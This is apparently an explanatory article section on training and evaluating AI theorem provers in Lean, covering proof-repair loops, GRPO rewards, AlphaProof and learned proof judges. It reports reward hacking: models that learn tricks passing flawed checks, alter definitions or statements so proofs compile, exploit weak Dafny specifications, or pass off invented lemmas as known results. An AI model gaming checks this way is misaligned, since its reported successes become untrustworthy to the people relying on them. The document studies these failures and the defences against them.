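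Someone has to read the argument to find out whether the mathematics was right. In *FATE*, Jiang, He and colleagues (2025) had experts read models' proofs of problems in advanced algebra. The models first wrote each proof in ordinary language and then translated it into Lean, and the ordinary-language proofs were correct much more often than the Lean versions. Of the attempts with a correct ordinary-language proof, nearly all (36 of 39 in one set and 70 of 71 in another) contained errors caused by poor command of Lean. For those attempts, the rejection gave almost no information about the models' mathematical reasoning.

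These models date from 2025, and newer ones write much better Lean, so a larger share of their remaining failures may be mathematical. Syntax also seems to matter less on some harder material. *CAM-Bench* (2026), which covers computational and applied mathematics, reports that attempts often failed because of a combination of missing library results, type errors and poorly divided proofs, and rarely because of an isolated syntax error.

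*LeanCat* (2025), a benchmark in category theory (an abstract theory of mathematical structures), reports two kinds of failure found by manual inspection. In some attempts the idea may have been fine, but misplaced brackets or illegal notation stopped Lean before it reached the argument. In others the idea was wrong and, in the paper's words, "no Lean patch can make it true". For instance, a model tried to prove that something exists by using an argument that would work only if there were nothing to find.

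## Repairing proofs from error messages

A model can use Lean's error messages to revise a failed proof and try again. The procedure is a simple loop:

1. Someone fixes the formal statement and a budget, such as a number of rounds or a time limit.
2. The model proposes a proof.
3. Lean checks it. If Lean accepts the proof and it uses only permitted axioms, the loop ends in success.
4. If the budget has run out, the loop ends without a result.
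5. Otherwise the model receives its failed proof, the error messages and any remaining goals.
6. The model writes a revised proof, and the loop returns to step 3.

For the theorem about two even numbers, the loop might go like this:

| Round | Script | Message from Lean, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `rw [hm, two_mul_distrib]` | Unknown identifier `two_mul_distrib` |
| 2 | `rw [hm, Nat.mul_add]` | Unsolved goals: `2 * a + n = 2 * a + 2 * b` |
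| 3 | `rw [hm, Nat.mul_add, hn]` | None |

The script in round 1 had two mistakes, an invented name and a missing use of `hn`. Lean reported the second only after the model had corrected the first.

The final check stays the same, so the loop only changes how often the model finds a proof and how much computing that takes.

*Compile to Compress* (2026) suggests that repair might work because proofs that look quite different often fail with the same error message and need a similar correction. A model can therefore learn a repair on one theorem and use it on another. The paper also calls the messages "lossy" because they leave out much of the mathematical context.

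### What the model gets back

Some systems revise a whole proof at a time. The model writes a complete script and gets it back with the error messages. This takes few exchanges with the prover, but the model has to write the whole script again, including the parts that worked.

Other systems work tactic by tactic. After each tactic, the prover returns either the new goals or an error, so the model always has the exact current goal. *Agentic Verification of Software Systems* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoRocq, a system of this kind for Rocq. AutoRocq also gives the model a tree of the proof so far, which shows the open goals and how they arose. In one example, the model essentially had to prove that a whole number i between −9 and 10 with i² ≥ 100 must be 10. Of the 59 tactics it tried, 48 failed, but it finished in under three minutes, while a Rocq expert needed 20.

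A third approach is to split the proof into lemmas. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025), from ByteDance, argues that working tactic by tactic requires too many exchanges with Lean, while writing whole proofs allows too few. Its model submits one lemma at a time, so an error message concerns only the lemma that failed. The system stores every lemma that compiles, and the model can cite it later without writing it again.

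### Repair compared with starting again

A repair loop uses more compute than a single attempt, so a fair test compares it with resampling, in which the model uses the same amount of compute to write new proofs without seeing its earlier ones.

In *Baldur*, First and Ringer (2023) trained a language model with 8 billion parameters to write whole Isabelle proofs and another to repair them. To train the repair model, they paired each failed proof and its error message with a human proof of the same theorem.

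On 6,336 test theorems, repairing each failed proof once produced 266 additional proofs. The gain was smaller when both methods were limited to 16 attempts per theorem. The model that writes fresh proofs proved 34.8% of the theorems with 16 attempts at each. When it wrote eight proofs per theorem and a second model repaired each failure once, the two together proved 36.3%, or about 95 more theorems. Giving the first model the lines that came before the theorem in its file helped more than repair, raising its score to 40.9%.

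A second round of repair also brought a small gain. One proof followed by two repairs solved 26.2% of the theorems, compared with 25.4% for three fresh proofs. First and Ringer think the training data limited the second round. Isabelle reports the first error, which is usually near the top of the proof, so the repair model had mostly learned to correct early mistakes.

Later models learned repair as part of their main training. In *Goedel-Prover-V2*, Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025) trained two Lean provers that reason at length before writing a proof. Half of the reinforcement learning tasks were repairs. With 32 attempts per problem, allowing two repairs per attempt raised the larger model's score on miniF2F from 88.1% to 90.4% and the number of PutnamBench problems it solved from 43 to 57.

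These comparisons favor repair, because 32 attempts with two repairs each can mean 96 proofs. The results for larger numbers of attempts on miniF2F allow a fairer comparison:

| Model size (parameters) | Most proofs per problem with repair | Solved | Fresh proofs per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 96 | 86.7% | 128 | 86.5% |
| 8 billion | 3,072 | 89.3% | 4,096 | 89.3% |
| 32 billion | 96 | 90.4% | 128 | 90.5% |
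| 32 billion | 3,072 | 92.6% | 4,096 | 92.2% |

Repair does about as well with three quarters as many proofs. The scores differ by at most 0.4 percentage points, which is one problem out of 244.

The larger model did better when Lin and colleagues allowed five repairs per attempt and gave it room for a longer history. It solved 92.7% of the problems with 32 attempts, or at most 192 proofs, per problem. Without repair, it solved 92.2% with 8,192 proofs per problem.

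Counting proofs understates the cost of repair, though, since the model has to process the old proof and the messages as well as the problem. Leang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Pythagoras-Prover*, estimate the cost of writing a tokens (words or parts of words) after an input of m tokens as

ma + a(a + 1)/2.

The computation needed for a repair can be measured by counting how many times the model has to relate a token it is writing to one already in the text. By this count, with the average lengths reported for Goedel-Prover-V2, the first repair takes about 2.3 times as much computation as a fresh proof, and the second about 2.8 times as much.

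Suppose a fresh proof attempt succeeds with a small probability p, and a repair takes c times as much compute. With the same compute, c fresh attempts would have a chance of about cp of producing at least one proof. Repair is therefore better only if it succeeds with a probability greater than cp. If p is 2% and c is 2.3, for example, the repair has to succeed more than 4.6% of the time.

Leang and colleagues' own prover doesn't repair proofs. On PutnamBench, it solved 88 problems with 1,024 attempts per problem, each written from scratch. Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 86 with 184 attempts per problem and two repairs per attempt, at about the same estimated cost. With 32 attempts per problem, Goedel-Prover-V2 solved 57 problems and Leang and colleagues' prover solved 48, though Goedel-Prover-V2's attempts again included repairs.

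This is weak evidence against repair, because the two models had different training. The compute formula also leaves out the computing that depends only on the number of tokens written, and the 1,024 fresh proofs took about 60% more tokens. Lin and colleagues' results are more informative because they compared each model with itself. They found that repair had a modest advantage in short loops and a larger one in long loops.

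### Whether the message itself helps

A repair may succeed because of the error message, because the model can build on its previous proof, or because it gets another try. Several experiments remove the message to test whether it makes a difference.

First and Ringer trained a second repair model that received the failed proof without the error message. This model did no better than resampling with the same amount of compute, so the failed proof alone was not enough. Lin and colleagues found that removing the error messages from their five-repair loop lowered the score significantly, while removing the model's reasoning from earlier rounds lowered it only slightly.

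Tu and colleagues tested AutoRocq, which uses the general-purpose model GPT-4.1, on 70 lemmas about C programs. They switched off one part of the system at a time. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

| Version of AutoRocq | Lemmas proved |
|---|---|
| Complete system | 31 |
| Without error messages | 27 |
| Without searching Rocq's libraries | 21 |

The error messages made a difference of only four lemmas, which could be chance. Being able to look things up mattered more.

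The largest effect comes from LLM2Cert, the system that looks for formulas guaranteeing that a controlled machine is stable or stays safe. Cao and colleagues took 26 conditions for which the first Lean proof had failed. They restarted the repair from the same failed proofs with three kinds of feedback, each with a limit of 900 seconds per condition:

| Feedback | Conditions proved | Average time |
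|---|---|---|
| Only that the proof failed | 1 | 874 seconds |
| Lean's unprocessed messages | 17 | 491 seconds |
| Structured feedback | 21 | 407 seconds |

The structured feedback gave the type of error, its location and the remaining goal. When a name was unknown, it also included similar lemmas from a search of Mathlib. Its advantage over the raw messages may therefore come from the search rather than the clearer presentation.

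Cao and colleagues' choice of conditions also favors structured feedback, because all 26 came from machines for which the system had already repaired at least one proof using this feedback. This selection could explain the difference between 17 and 21, but is unlikely to explain the one between 1 and 17. The experiment doesn't show that repair beats resampling, because every version started from a failed proof.

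Error messages probably help most when the mistake is in the Lean code, such as an unknown name, and least when the plan of the proof is wrong.

### Repairing one lemma at a time

Splitting a proof into lemmas makes it easier to change part of the plan. *Seed-Prover 1.5* combines three models. One writes a proof in ordinary language, another turns it into a Lean outline with `sorry` in place of each lemma's proof, and a third, the agent, tries to prove or disprove each lemma. If the agent can't do either, the system splits the lemma further. If the agent disproves a lemma, the system revises the outline.

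The agent can check Lean code, search Mathlib and run Python programs. Each run ends after 28 uses of these tools or 64,000 tokens. The agent can then summarize what it tried and start a new run from the summary.

| Problems | Agent alone | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| PutnamBench | 54% | 88% |
| FATE-H (graduate level) | 57% | 80% |
| FATE-X (doctoral level and beyond) | 10% | 33% |

The agent alone had eight attempts at each problem, with up to eight runs per attempt. The full system also solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition within nine hours. Splitting accounts for only part of the improvement, because the full system also works from the ordinary-language proof and can use more computing.

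Tan compared the two approaches with the same underlying model. On a pilot set of programming tasks in Lean, repairing the whole solution worked for 46.2% of the tasks, while splitting the tasks and then repairing the proofs worked for 69.2%. On a larger benchmark, the second approach solved 7 of 42 tasks that had remained unsolved, but early results on a real cryptography library were weak.

Easy theorems may not need splitting. The system in *Gödel's Poetry* (2025) first tries to repair the whole proof, by default with two corrections in each of up to 32 passes, and divides the theorem into subgoals only if that fails. Lin and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which the prover works separately on the goal that remains unsolved and inserts the result into the original proof. With the same amount of computation, this raised the score on miniF2F by one to two percentage points.

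The agents that formalized Fermat's Last Theorem in 2026 also worked on many separate statements, but one successful project can't show how much the error messages contributed.

### How repair loops fail

A revision can change the error message without bringing the proof closer to completion. For example, if the theorem about even numbers is missing the hypothesis `hn`, a model may try one arithmetic tactic after another on the remaining goal, though none can work.

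LLM2Cert discourages this by asking the model to prove intermediate facts, such as the sign or range of a term, before it tries a failed tactic again. If one of these facts is false or lacks a hypothesis, its proof fails separately and the problem is easier to find. The model also must not change helper lemmas that Lean has accepted.

Repair loops can also repeat the same attempt, especially when the model needs a fact that the error message doesn't include. If an error persists, AutoRocq has the model search Rocq's libraries. In the example with i² ≥ 100, the model searched for inequalities between two products and found a lemma that the proof needed.

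AutoRocq proved the most lemmas, 31 of 70, when it searched after three errors. It proved 26 when it searched after one error and 27 when it waited for five, although these differences are small. How much an agent searches depends on the material. The agent in *Seed-Prover 1.5* searched Mathlib about ten times per run on FATE-H but only once or twice on Putnam problems.

Another way to avoid repetition is to use a different kind of prover. Tu and colleagues had AutoRocq try CoqHammer, a tool that passes goals to automatic provers, once wherever a tactic failed. AutoRocq then proved 18 of 60 lemmas about the Linux kernel, up from 12.

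A false plan is harder to repair, because each revision tends to keep it. Leang and colleagues report that later rounds often inherit a logical error from the first proof, and that a fresh attempt avoids this. *Seed-Prover 1.5* starts again from a summary, which preserves useful work but may also preserve the wrong idea. Trying to disprove the lemmas can expose a false plan directly. Tan's system also has an evaluator that stops a line of work when it isn't making progress.

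The easiest way to remove an error may be to weaken the theorem statement. LLM2Cert prevents this by locking the theorem and its definitions, so that the model supplies only the proof. It rejects `sorry`, new axioms and new imports, and checks that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Leang and colleagues check that the original statement appears word for word in the model's output. This is weaker protection, because LongCat's model had learned to keep the statement's wording and change the definitions it uses.

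A model may also wrongly conclude that the theorem is false. In LLM2Cert, it must support such a claim with a counterexample in exact fractions, which a program checks. If the counterexample fails the check, the model must continue with the proof.

When the task is to write the theorem statement itself, the statement can't be fixed in advance. In *MiniF2F in Rocq*, Viennot, Baudart and colleagues (2025) used language models to translate the 488 miniF2F problems into Rocq. They began with single requests and later used conversations in which the models received the errors from failed attempts. The number of translated statements rose with each stage and reached 478. Each stage also gave the models more attempts, so the error messages may not explain the whole increase.

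The total counts well-formed statements, not proofs. Zhang and colleagues found with Lean that a model may also change the meaning of a statement to make it compile.

*Ax-Prover* (2025) describes an agent that sometimes stops while errors remain. A separate verifier therefore compiles the final file and rejects it if it contains an error or `sorry`.

Fixed limits keep a repair loop from running forever. LLM2Cert allows six rounds of proof and 900 seconds for each condition. It separately allows up to three corrections of the answer's format and three of unknown names, so a misplaced bracket doesn't use up a round of proof. The whole search for one machine can take up to 2,400 seconds and try up to five candidate formulas.

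Within these limits, the system found and verified a formula for 81 of 105 machines, and it needed no feedback for 63 of those 81. Ten of the other 24 runs ended when a request to the Lean agent timed out or the overall time ran out. Only one ended because the model reported that it couldn't complete a proof.

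## Proof checking as a training reward

Training uses the results of Lean's checks to improve the model, whereas a repair loop may find a proof but leaves the model no better at proving the next theorem. Because Lean checks every attempt automatically, a model can practice on millions of problems without a mathematician grading its work. This works only if the model can already solve some of the problems and the evaluation program doesn't accept fake proofs.

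### Expert iteration

Expert iteration is the simpler of the two usual methods:

1. The model writes several proofs for each formal statement in a large collection.
2. Lean checks them, and the evaluation program keeps the ones that pass.
3. The model trains on the kept proofs in the same way as it first learned from human text, by predicting each next word.
4. The retrained model goes back to the collection, where it can now solve some of the problems that defeated it before.

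The LongCat team used this method to prepare *LongCat-Flash-Prover* for reinforcement learning. To prevent overfitting (memorizing particular solutions), they kept only one solution per problem in the first stage of training, favoring short ones. They dropped a problem once the model had solved it on every attempt in two successive rounds, and kept problems the model had never solved for later rounds.

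Expert iteration does not use failed attempts. If seven of eight scripts for the theorem about even numbers cite an invented lemma, the model trains only on the eighth script and gets no signal against inventing lemmas.

### Reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1

In reinforcement learning, failures count too. The simplest reward is 1 if Lean accepts the proof and 0 otherwise. Kim and Yun (2026), in *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean*, describe a widely used way to train on such rewards, called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of attempts at the same problem, and the training program compares each attempt with the rest of its group. The advantage of attempt i is

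Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r),

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group.

Suppose Lean accepts one attempt out of eight. The mean is 1/8 = 0.125 and the standard deviation is √(0.125 × 0.875) ≈ 0.331. The successful attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ 2.65, and each failure has (0 − 0.125)/0.331 ≈ −0.38. Other groups of eight give these values:

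| Accepted attempts | Advantage of each success | Advantage of each failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none |

A rare success on a hard problem therefore counts seven times as much as one of seven successes on an easy problem.

Training then makes every token of an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. To keep one lucky group from changing the model too much, GRPO limits each update. If ρ is a token's new probability divided by its old one, training tries to increase

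min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A),

where "clip" replaces a ratio outside the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε with the nearest end of that range. If ε is 0.2 and the advantage is positive, for example, training gains nothing more from a token once it is 20% more likely than before.

If GRPO didn't subtract the mean, failures would have an advantage of zero and only accepted proofs would affect the model. The method would then closely resemble expert iteration in small rounds.

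### When most attempts fail

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of eight contains no success with probability (1 − p)⁸. At a success rate of 1%, this is 92%. In those groups all the rewards are equal, every advantage is zero, and the model learns nothing. The same happens when all eight attempts succeed, so only mixed groups are useful:

| Success rate | Groups of eight with both successes and failures |
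|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 7.7% |
| 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 99% |
| 99% | 7.7% |

If 1% of attempts succeed, the model has to write about 100 proofs to get one useful group. Larger groups help only a little. With 64 attempts per group, 53% of groups still contain no success, and the success rate per attempt doesn't change.

Lean also has to check all these failures. Vamshi and Yang describe Kimina Lean Server, which keeps a pool of Lean processes running to check many proofs in parallel. Kim and Yun stopped Lean after 15 seconds per proof. A correct proof that takes longer then counts as a failure and gets a negative advantage if another attempt succeeds. Such false rejections slow training, since a success rate of 1% becomes 0.5% if half the correct proofs time out, but they don't reward the model for fake proofs.

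### Why false acceptances are worse

Suppose 1% of a model's attempts are right, and a judge accepts all of those along with 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 right ones and 495 wrong ones, so only 17% of the accepted attempts are right. If the judge instead accepts 0.01% of the wrong ones, it accepts only about one wrong attempt, and 99% of the accepted attempts are right.

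In general, if a share a of the attempts are right and the judge passes a share f of the wrong ones, the share of accepted solutions that are right is

a / (a + f(1 − a)).

Harder problems need a stricter judge because correct attempts are rarer. If only 0.01% of attempts are correct, then even with a judge that errs on only 0.01% of attempts, about half of the accepted solutions will be wrong.

This calculation understates the danger because it treats f as fixed. Training makes the model submit more of the wrong attempts that the judge passes. Suppose one attempt in a thousand contains a trick that gets any statement past the checks. On problems that the model can't yet solve, only the trick earns a reward. At first only 0.8% of groups of eight contain the trick, but in nearly all of those it appears once and gets an advantage of 2.65, while the other seven attempts get −0.38 each. By the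 time the trick appears in a tenth of all attempts, 57% of groups contain it and push the model towards it. The trick therefore spreads slowly at first and then very quickly. A process like this would explain the sudden jump in the pass rate of LongCat's model.

LongCat's results also show how much f can change. The model trained with the original checks wrote proofs for 1,024 problems, and 738 of them failed the repaired check. The original checks passed 713 of those 738, a false acceptance rate of 97%. For the model trained with the repaired reward, the same original checks passed 203 of 525 bad proofs, or 39%. Measuring a judge's error rate before training could therefore badly underestimate its error rate afterwards.

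Tan ran into the same problem with Dafny, a programming language whose verifier automatically checks whether a program meets its specification. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward for verified programs from 2.2% to 58.1%, but the models had learned to exploit weak specifications. For example, if the specification for a sorting program required only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list would meet it. A better verifier would not have prevented this, because the programs did meet their specifications. Tan removed the vulnerable tasks and trained again, this time letting the model see the verifier's feedback between attempts. The pass rate on the remaining tasks rose from 9.7% to 31.1%. The two results come from different sets of tasks, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much of the first result came from exploiting weak specifications.

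### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof used this kind of feedback to train on a very large scale. It combines a language model with AlphaZero, a reinforcement learning algorithm that had mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. AlphaProof searches through possible proof steps in Lean, and each proof that Lean verifies reinforces the language model.

People have written far too few Lean proofs for this kind of training. Google DeepMind therefore used a version of its Gemini model to translate about one million problems from ordinary language into Lean, according to its *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that this produced about 80 million formal statements, from middle-school exercises to olympiad problems.

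Many of these statements are probably misformalizations, but this matters less in training than in a benchmark. AlphaProof tries to disprove each statement as well as prove it, so a false statement can still lead to a verified proof of its negation. A true statement is useful practice even if it differs from the original problem. Statements with contradictory hypotheses are more harmful, because the model earns a reward for finding the contradiction.

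DeepMind trained AlphaProof for several weeks before the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. People translated the six contest problems into Lean by hand. AlphaProof solved three of them, including the hardest, which only five contestants solved. A second system, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem. Together the two systems scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. They solved one problem within minutes but took up to three days for others, whereas contestants have two sessions of four and a half hours. Nature published the method in November 2025. The researchers acknowledge limitations on other kinds of difficult problems, according to Nature Asia's press release *A mathematics medal-worthy AI system* (2025).

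By 2026 AlphaProof had become a tool for more general models. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which Gemini 3.1 Pro outlines a proof and can call AlphaProof to prove or disprove the missing parts. The agent solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. It also proved 44 of 492 open conjectures from an online encyclopedia of integer sequences.

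Tsoukalas and colleagues then gave the nine Erdős problems to a much simpler agent, which had only Gemini, Lean's error messages and a tool for editing the proof. It solved all nine, though at a higher cost on the hardest ones. They see this as part of a shift from specially trained provers to simple loops around general models. Training on formal proofs may still be useful, since Gemini may have had such training too. The comparison also leaves out the 344 problems the first agent failed to solve, some of which the simpler agent might have solved.

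### Three provers with published weights

Several other groups trained models with Lean's verdicts and released the results for anyone to download. *Kimina-Prover* and *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (2025) both used reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's work concentrated on breaking a hard theorem into smaller goals, which a model can prove separately. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* combined several of these ideas in one pipeline for producing training data:

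1. One model translates a problem into Lean. Lean checks that the statement compiles, and another model judges whether it has the right meaning.
2. A second model tries to write the whole proof at once.
3. If every attempt fails, that model takes the attempt with the fewest errors and revises it using Lean's messages.
4. If that fails too, a third model writes an outline with unproved lemmas, and the second model tries to prove each lemma.

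The successes from every stage become training examples. The stage at which a problem falls also gives a rough measure of its difficulty.

The LongCat team compared the finished model with the two earlier ones:

| Model | miniF2F, 32 attempts | miniF2F, other budgets | PutnamBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimina-Prover-72B | 84.0% | 92.2% (with training on the test problems) | 3.9% (32 attempts) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B | 82.4% | 88.9% (8,192 attempts) | 7.1% (1,024 attempts) |
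| LongCat-Flash-Prover | 93.9% | 97.1% (72 attempts) | 41.5% (118 attempts) |

These scores aren't strictly comparable. The team replaced benchmark statements that seemed unfaithful with versions written by its own model, but took many of the other models' scores from earlier reports. The papers also count attempts differently.

Much of LongCat's lead comes from how the model uses Lean during the test. When it wrote whole proofs without feedback, it solved 84.4% of miniF2F, about the same as Kimina-Prover, although it has 560 billion parameters (about 27 billion of them active at a time) and Kimina-Prover has 72 billion. On PutnamBench, it solved 4.9% without feedback, 10.4% with Lean's feedback, and 28.9% when it could also split the proof into lemmas, each time with a limit of 32 attempts.

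Newer systems have overtaken all three. Seed-Prover 1.5 had already solved 88% of PutnamBench in 2025, though its budget may have been much larger. The LongCat team found that general-purpose models did poorly on miniF2F, where Claude Opus 4.5 solved 65.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 56.2%. The team concluded that skill at formal proof "does not readily emerge" from general reasoning or coding ability. That conclusion has turned out to be a poor guide to which models prove theorems best. Within a year, Claude had formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and, working with Alpöge, produced the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified in November 2026. Anthropic may have trained Claude on formal proofs, so its success doesn't show that the skill emerged from general ability.

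### Getting a signal from hard problems

The simplest way to avoid wasted groups is to choose problems of the right difficulty. For reinforcement learning, the LongCat team used only problems the model had solved on some attempts but not all. As the model improves, problems it used to fail every time begin to produce mixed groups and can be added to the training set.

Splitting a theorem into lemmas also raises the success rate. Suppose a proof needs four lemmas, and the model proves each with probability 30%. If the lemmas are independent, the model proves all four in one attempt with probability 0.3⁴ ≈ 0.8%, so only about 6% of groups of eight attempts contain a success. If it works on one lemma at a time, about 94% of groups contain a proof of that lemma.

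The agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues built benefits from lemmas in a similar way, although it searches for a proof without training the model. In one run on a problem about sums of numbers with restricted digits, AlphaProof proved three of four lemmas in ten minutes. Gemini split the fourth into smaller lemmas and, after some more editing, AlphaProof proved all the remaining goals in under three minutes. But a person or a program has to find true lemmas that together imply the theorem, which may be the hardest part of the problem.

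A model can also train on the test problem itself. During the 2024 olympiad, AlphaProof generated variations of a contest problem, such as simpler versions or special cases, and tried to prove them along with the original. Each verified proof reinforced the model, until it could solve the original problem. Kimina-Prover's 92.2% in the table above comes from this kind of training, compared with 87.7% for 1,024 ordinary attempts per problem. The computing budget behind the higher score isn't known, so part of the improvement may come from more computing.

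Training on the test problems is a legitimate way to find proofs here, because the model sees only the statements and Lean must still accept the final proof. It would normally be cheating, because the model would see the answers. The score measures the whole procedure, including this training, so it doesn't show what the model could do before it saw the problems.

### Partial credit for steps

GRPO gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If a proof has nine good lines and fails on the tenth, training discourages all ten equally. Kim and Yun tried to fix this with Lean's reports on individual tactics. Every tactic in an accepted proof scores 1. In a rejected proof, tactics before the first error score d₁, and the first faulty tactic and everything after it score d₂. The program subtracts the group's success rate from each tactic's score and adds the result to the advantage of the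 tactic's first token.

Take this failed script for the theorem about even numbers:

```lean
  rw [hm]
  rw [two_mul_distrib]
  rw [hn]
```

The first line scores d₁. The second cites an invented lemma and scores d₂. The third would have worked on its own but also scores d₂ because it follows an error. The model now gets some information about which lines were acceptable, even if all eight attempts fail.

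The gains were small. With 64 attempts per problem, the training raised the miniF2F score of the model STP-Lean from 56.7% to 59.2%, while its ProofNet score barely changed (19.1% to 19.0%). Both comparisons are with the model before this training, so they don't isolate the effect of partial credit, but Kim and Yun report that partial credit beat a reward for the outcome alone in most of their settings.

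*Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) had less success with other fine-grained rewards. A reward based on the number of tactics helped slightly. Rewards for using more powerful tactics or for reducing the number of goals efficiently did slightly worse than the plain reward for success or failure.

One reason may be that an error-free step isn't necessarily progress. Ideally, a step's credit would depend on how much it changed the chance of finishing the proof, and Kim and Yun interpret their method as approximating this. But Lean doesn't report that chance. When `generalize` turns 2 + 3 = 5 into 2 + x = 5, the chance of finishing drops to zero, yet Lean reports no error. Partial credit could also reward padding. If no attempt at a problem succeeds, the group's success rate is zero, so with a positive d₁ the model earns credit for every harmless tactic it adds before the first error.

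### Learned judges of formal proofs

Another way to get a finer reward is to have a language model judge how good a failed proof is. Ulusan and colleagues designed FormalRewardBench, their set of paired correct and wrong proofs, to test such judges. It has 50 pairs for each of five kinds of wrong proof:

| Kind | The wrong proof |
|---|---|
| Small edit | A correct proof with one damaging change |
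| Misleading comments | A failed proof with comments that defend its reasoning |
| Python | A Python program in place of a Lean proof |
| Typical mistake | A proof with an error that models often make, such as using the wrong hypothesis |
| Long-winded | A long, sophisticated-looking proof that fails |

Claude Opus 4.5 did best both at comparing the two proofs directly and at scoring each one separately. When scoring separately, it gave the correct proof the higher score in 70.1% of pairs. It had also written most of the wrong proofs, which may have raised or lowered its results.

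Models trained to write Lean proofs did much worse than Claude at picking the correct proof from a pair. Claude succeeded on 59.8% of pairs, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B on 9.4%, and the 8-billion-parameter version of Goedel-Prover-V2 on 0.4%. Ulusan and colleagues attribute this to training that teaches models to produce proofs but not to find errors in them. The models may also have tended to choose a proof by its position. Each pair was shown in both orders and a judge had to be right both times, so one that always picked the first proof would score zero.

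Newer models are probably better judges, but they would have to be extremely good to replace Lean. If 1% of attempts are right and a judge wrongly passes 1% of the others, about half of the accepted proofs are wrong, even before the model learns to exploit the judge. Ulusan and colleagues describe Lean's verdicts as "perfectly accurate". That overstates the accuracy of many evaluation programs, as LongCat's experience shows, but Lean's errors are at least software faults that can be fixed.

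It is safer to use a learned judge only to rank unfinished proofs, while Lean alone determines which proofs are complete. Tsoukalas and colleagues do this in their proof search, where a cheaper Gemini model compares unfinished proofs for plausibility, clarity and novelty. These comparisons give each proof an Elo rating, like a chess player's, which the agent uses to choose which proofs to build on.

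Even here, the ratings could mislead. Tsoukalas and colleagues examined the highest-rated unfinished proofs for a sample of problems that the agent had failed to solve. Many put the whole difficulty into one lemma that restated the theorem in a slightly different form and had `sorry` as its proof. Telling the agent not to do this didn't stop it. Other proofs relied on lemmas that the agent had invented but described as known results. Lean didn't accept any of these proofs as finished, but if the ratings had been a training reward, the model would probably have learned to write more such proofs.

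### Whether formal training improves informal reasoning

Training on formal proofs might also make a model better at reasoning in ordinary language. Many prover models write out an informal argument before the Lean code, and GRPO applies the same advantage to both. If sound arguments lead to accepted proofs more often than unsound ones, training should favor sound arguments. But Lean checks only the code, so a model that reasons badly and then finds a proof by trying standard tactics gets the same reward as one that reasons well.

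The most direct evidence comes from the LongCat team, who compared their prover with LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601, an earlier general-purpose model from the same company:

| Test | General model | Prover |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 99.6% | 97.7% |
| HMMT 2025 (competition mathematics) | 93.4% | 90.8% |
| IMO-AnswerBench (olympiad mathematics) | 78.6% | 77.3% |
| AMO-Bench, English (olympiad mathematics) | 61.6% | 62.2% |
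| AMO-Bench, Chinese | 56.8% | 57.3% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 80.5% | 79.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 82.8% | 81.8% |
| OJBench (programming) | 42.2% | 41.8% |

The prover did worse on six of the eight tests, and the team concluded that formal training causes some loss of informal reasoning. Both gains were on AMO-Bench, which has the lowest scores of the mathematics tests. This is consistent with formal training helping with harder arguments, but differences of half a percentage point could easily be chance.

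The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of formal training, because the models also differed in other ways. The prover started from an earlier checkpoint than the general model, and its training included ordinary conversation, science and programming to preserve its other abilities. The losses might have been larger without that material, or absent if both models had started from the same checkpoint and received the same amount of general training.

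FormalRewardBench gives some indirect evidence against transfer, since the specialized provers couldn't reliably recognize a correct proof even in Lean. Transfer in the other direction looks stronger. The LongCat team gave models eight attempts to translate each PutnamBench problem into Lean. Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded on 93.5% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro on 90.8%, although the team says neither was trained specifically for this task. The best earlier model built for translation succeeded on 85.9%.

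A fair test would train two copies of the same model with equal compute, one on formal proofs and the other on ordinary mathematics problems with checkable answers. Experts would then grade the proofs each copy wrote for new problems in ordinary language, without knowing which copy had written which proof. Neither the LongCat team nor Ulusan and colleagues ran such an experiment.

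## Formal checking compared with other ways of judging reasoning

Language models do most of their mathematical reasoning in ordinary language, which Lean can't check directly. Researchers usually judge this reasoning by comparing the final answer with a known one, or by having people or other models read the argument. The table compares these methods with formal checking:

| Judge | What it examines | Main cost | Where it works |
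|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer matching | Only the answer | Almost none | Problems with a short answer that someone already knows |
| Human graders | The whole argument | Experts' time | Any subject that has experts |
| General language models | The whole argument | One or more model calls per proof | Any subject the model knows well enough |
| Models trained to check proofs | The whole argument | Expert grades for training, then model calls | Subjects similar to the training problems |
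| Formal checking | A formal statement and its formal proof | Writing the formal version | Claims that someone can state formally |

Nobody seems to have tested all five on the same solutions, so the available error rates come from tests of very different difficulty.

### Final answers and human grades

Developers commonly train models to reason about mathematics by rewarding correct final answers. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) point out in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that a model can reach a correct answer through flawed logic or lucky mistakes. For example, a student who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets 1/4, and a judge that looks only at the answer would accept the solution even though the method fails for almost every other fraction.

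Answer matching also can't assess a proof, because the conclusion is already in the question. Shao and colleagues report that models trained on final answers still often write invalid proofs, and often approve obviously flawed ones when asked to check them.

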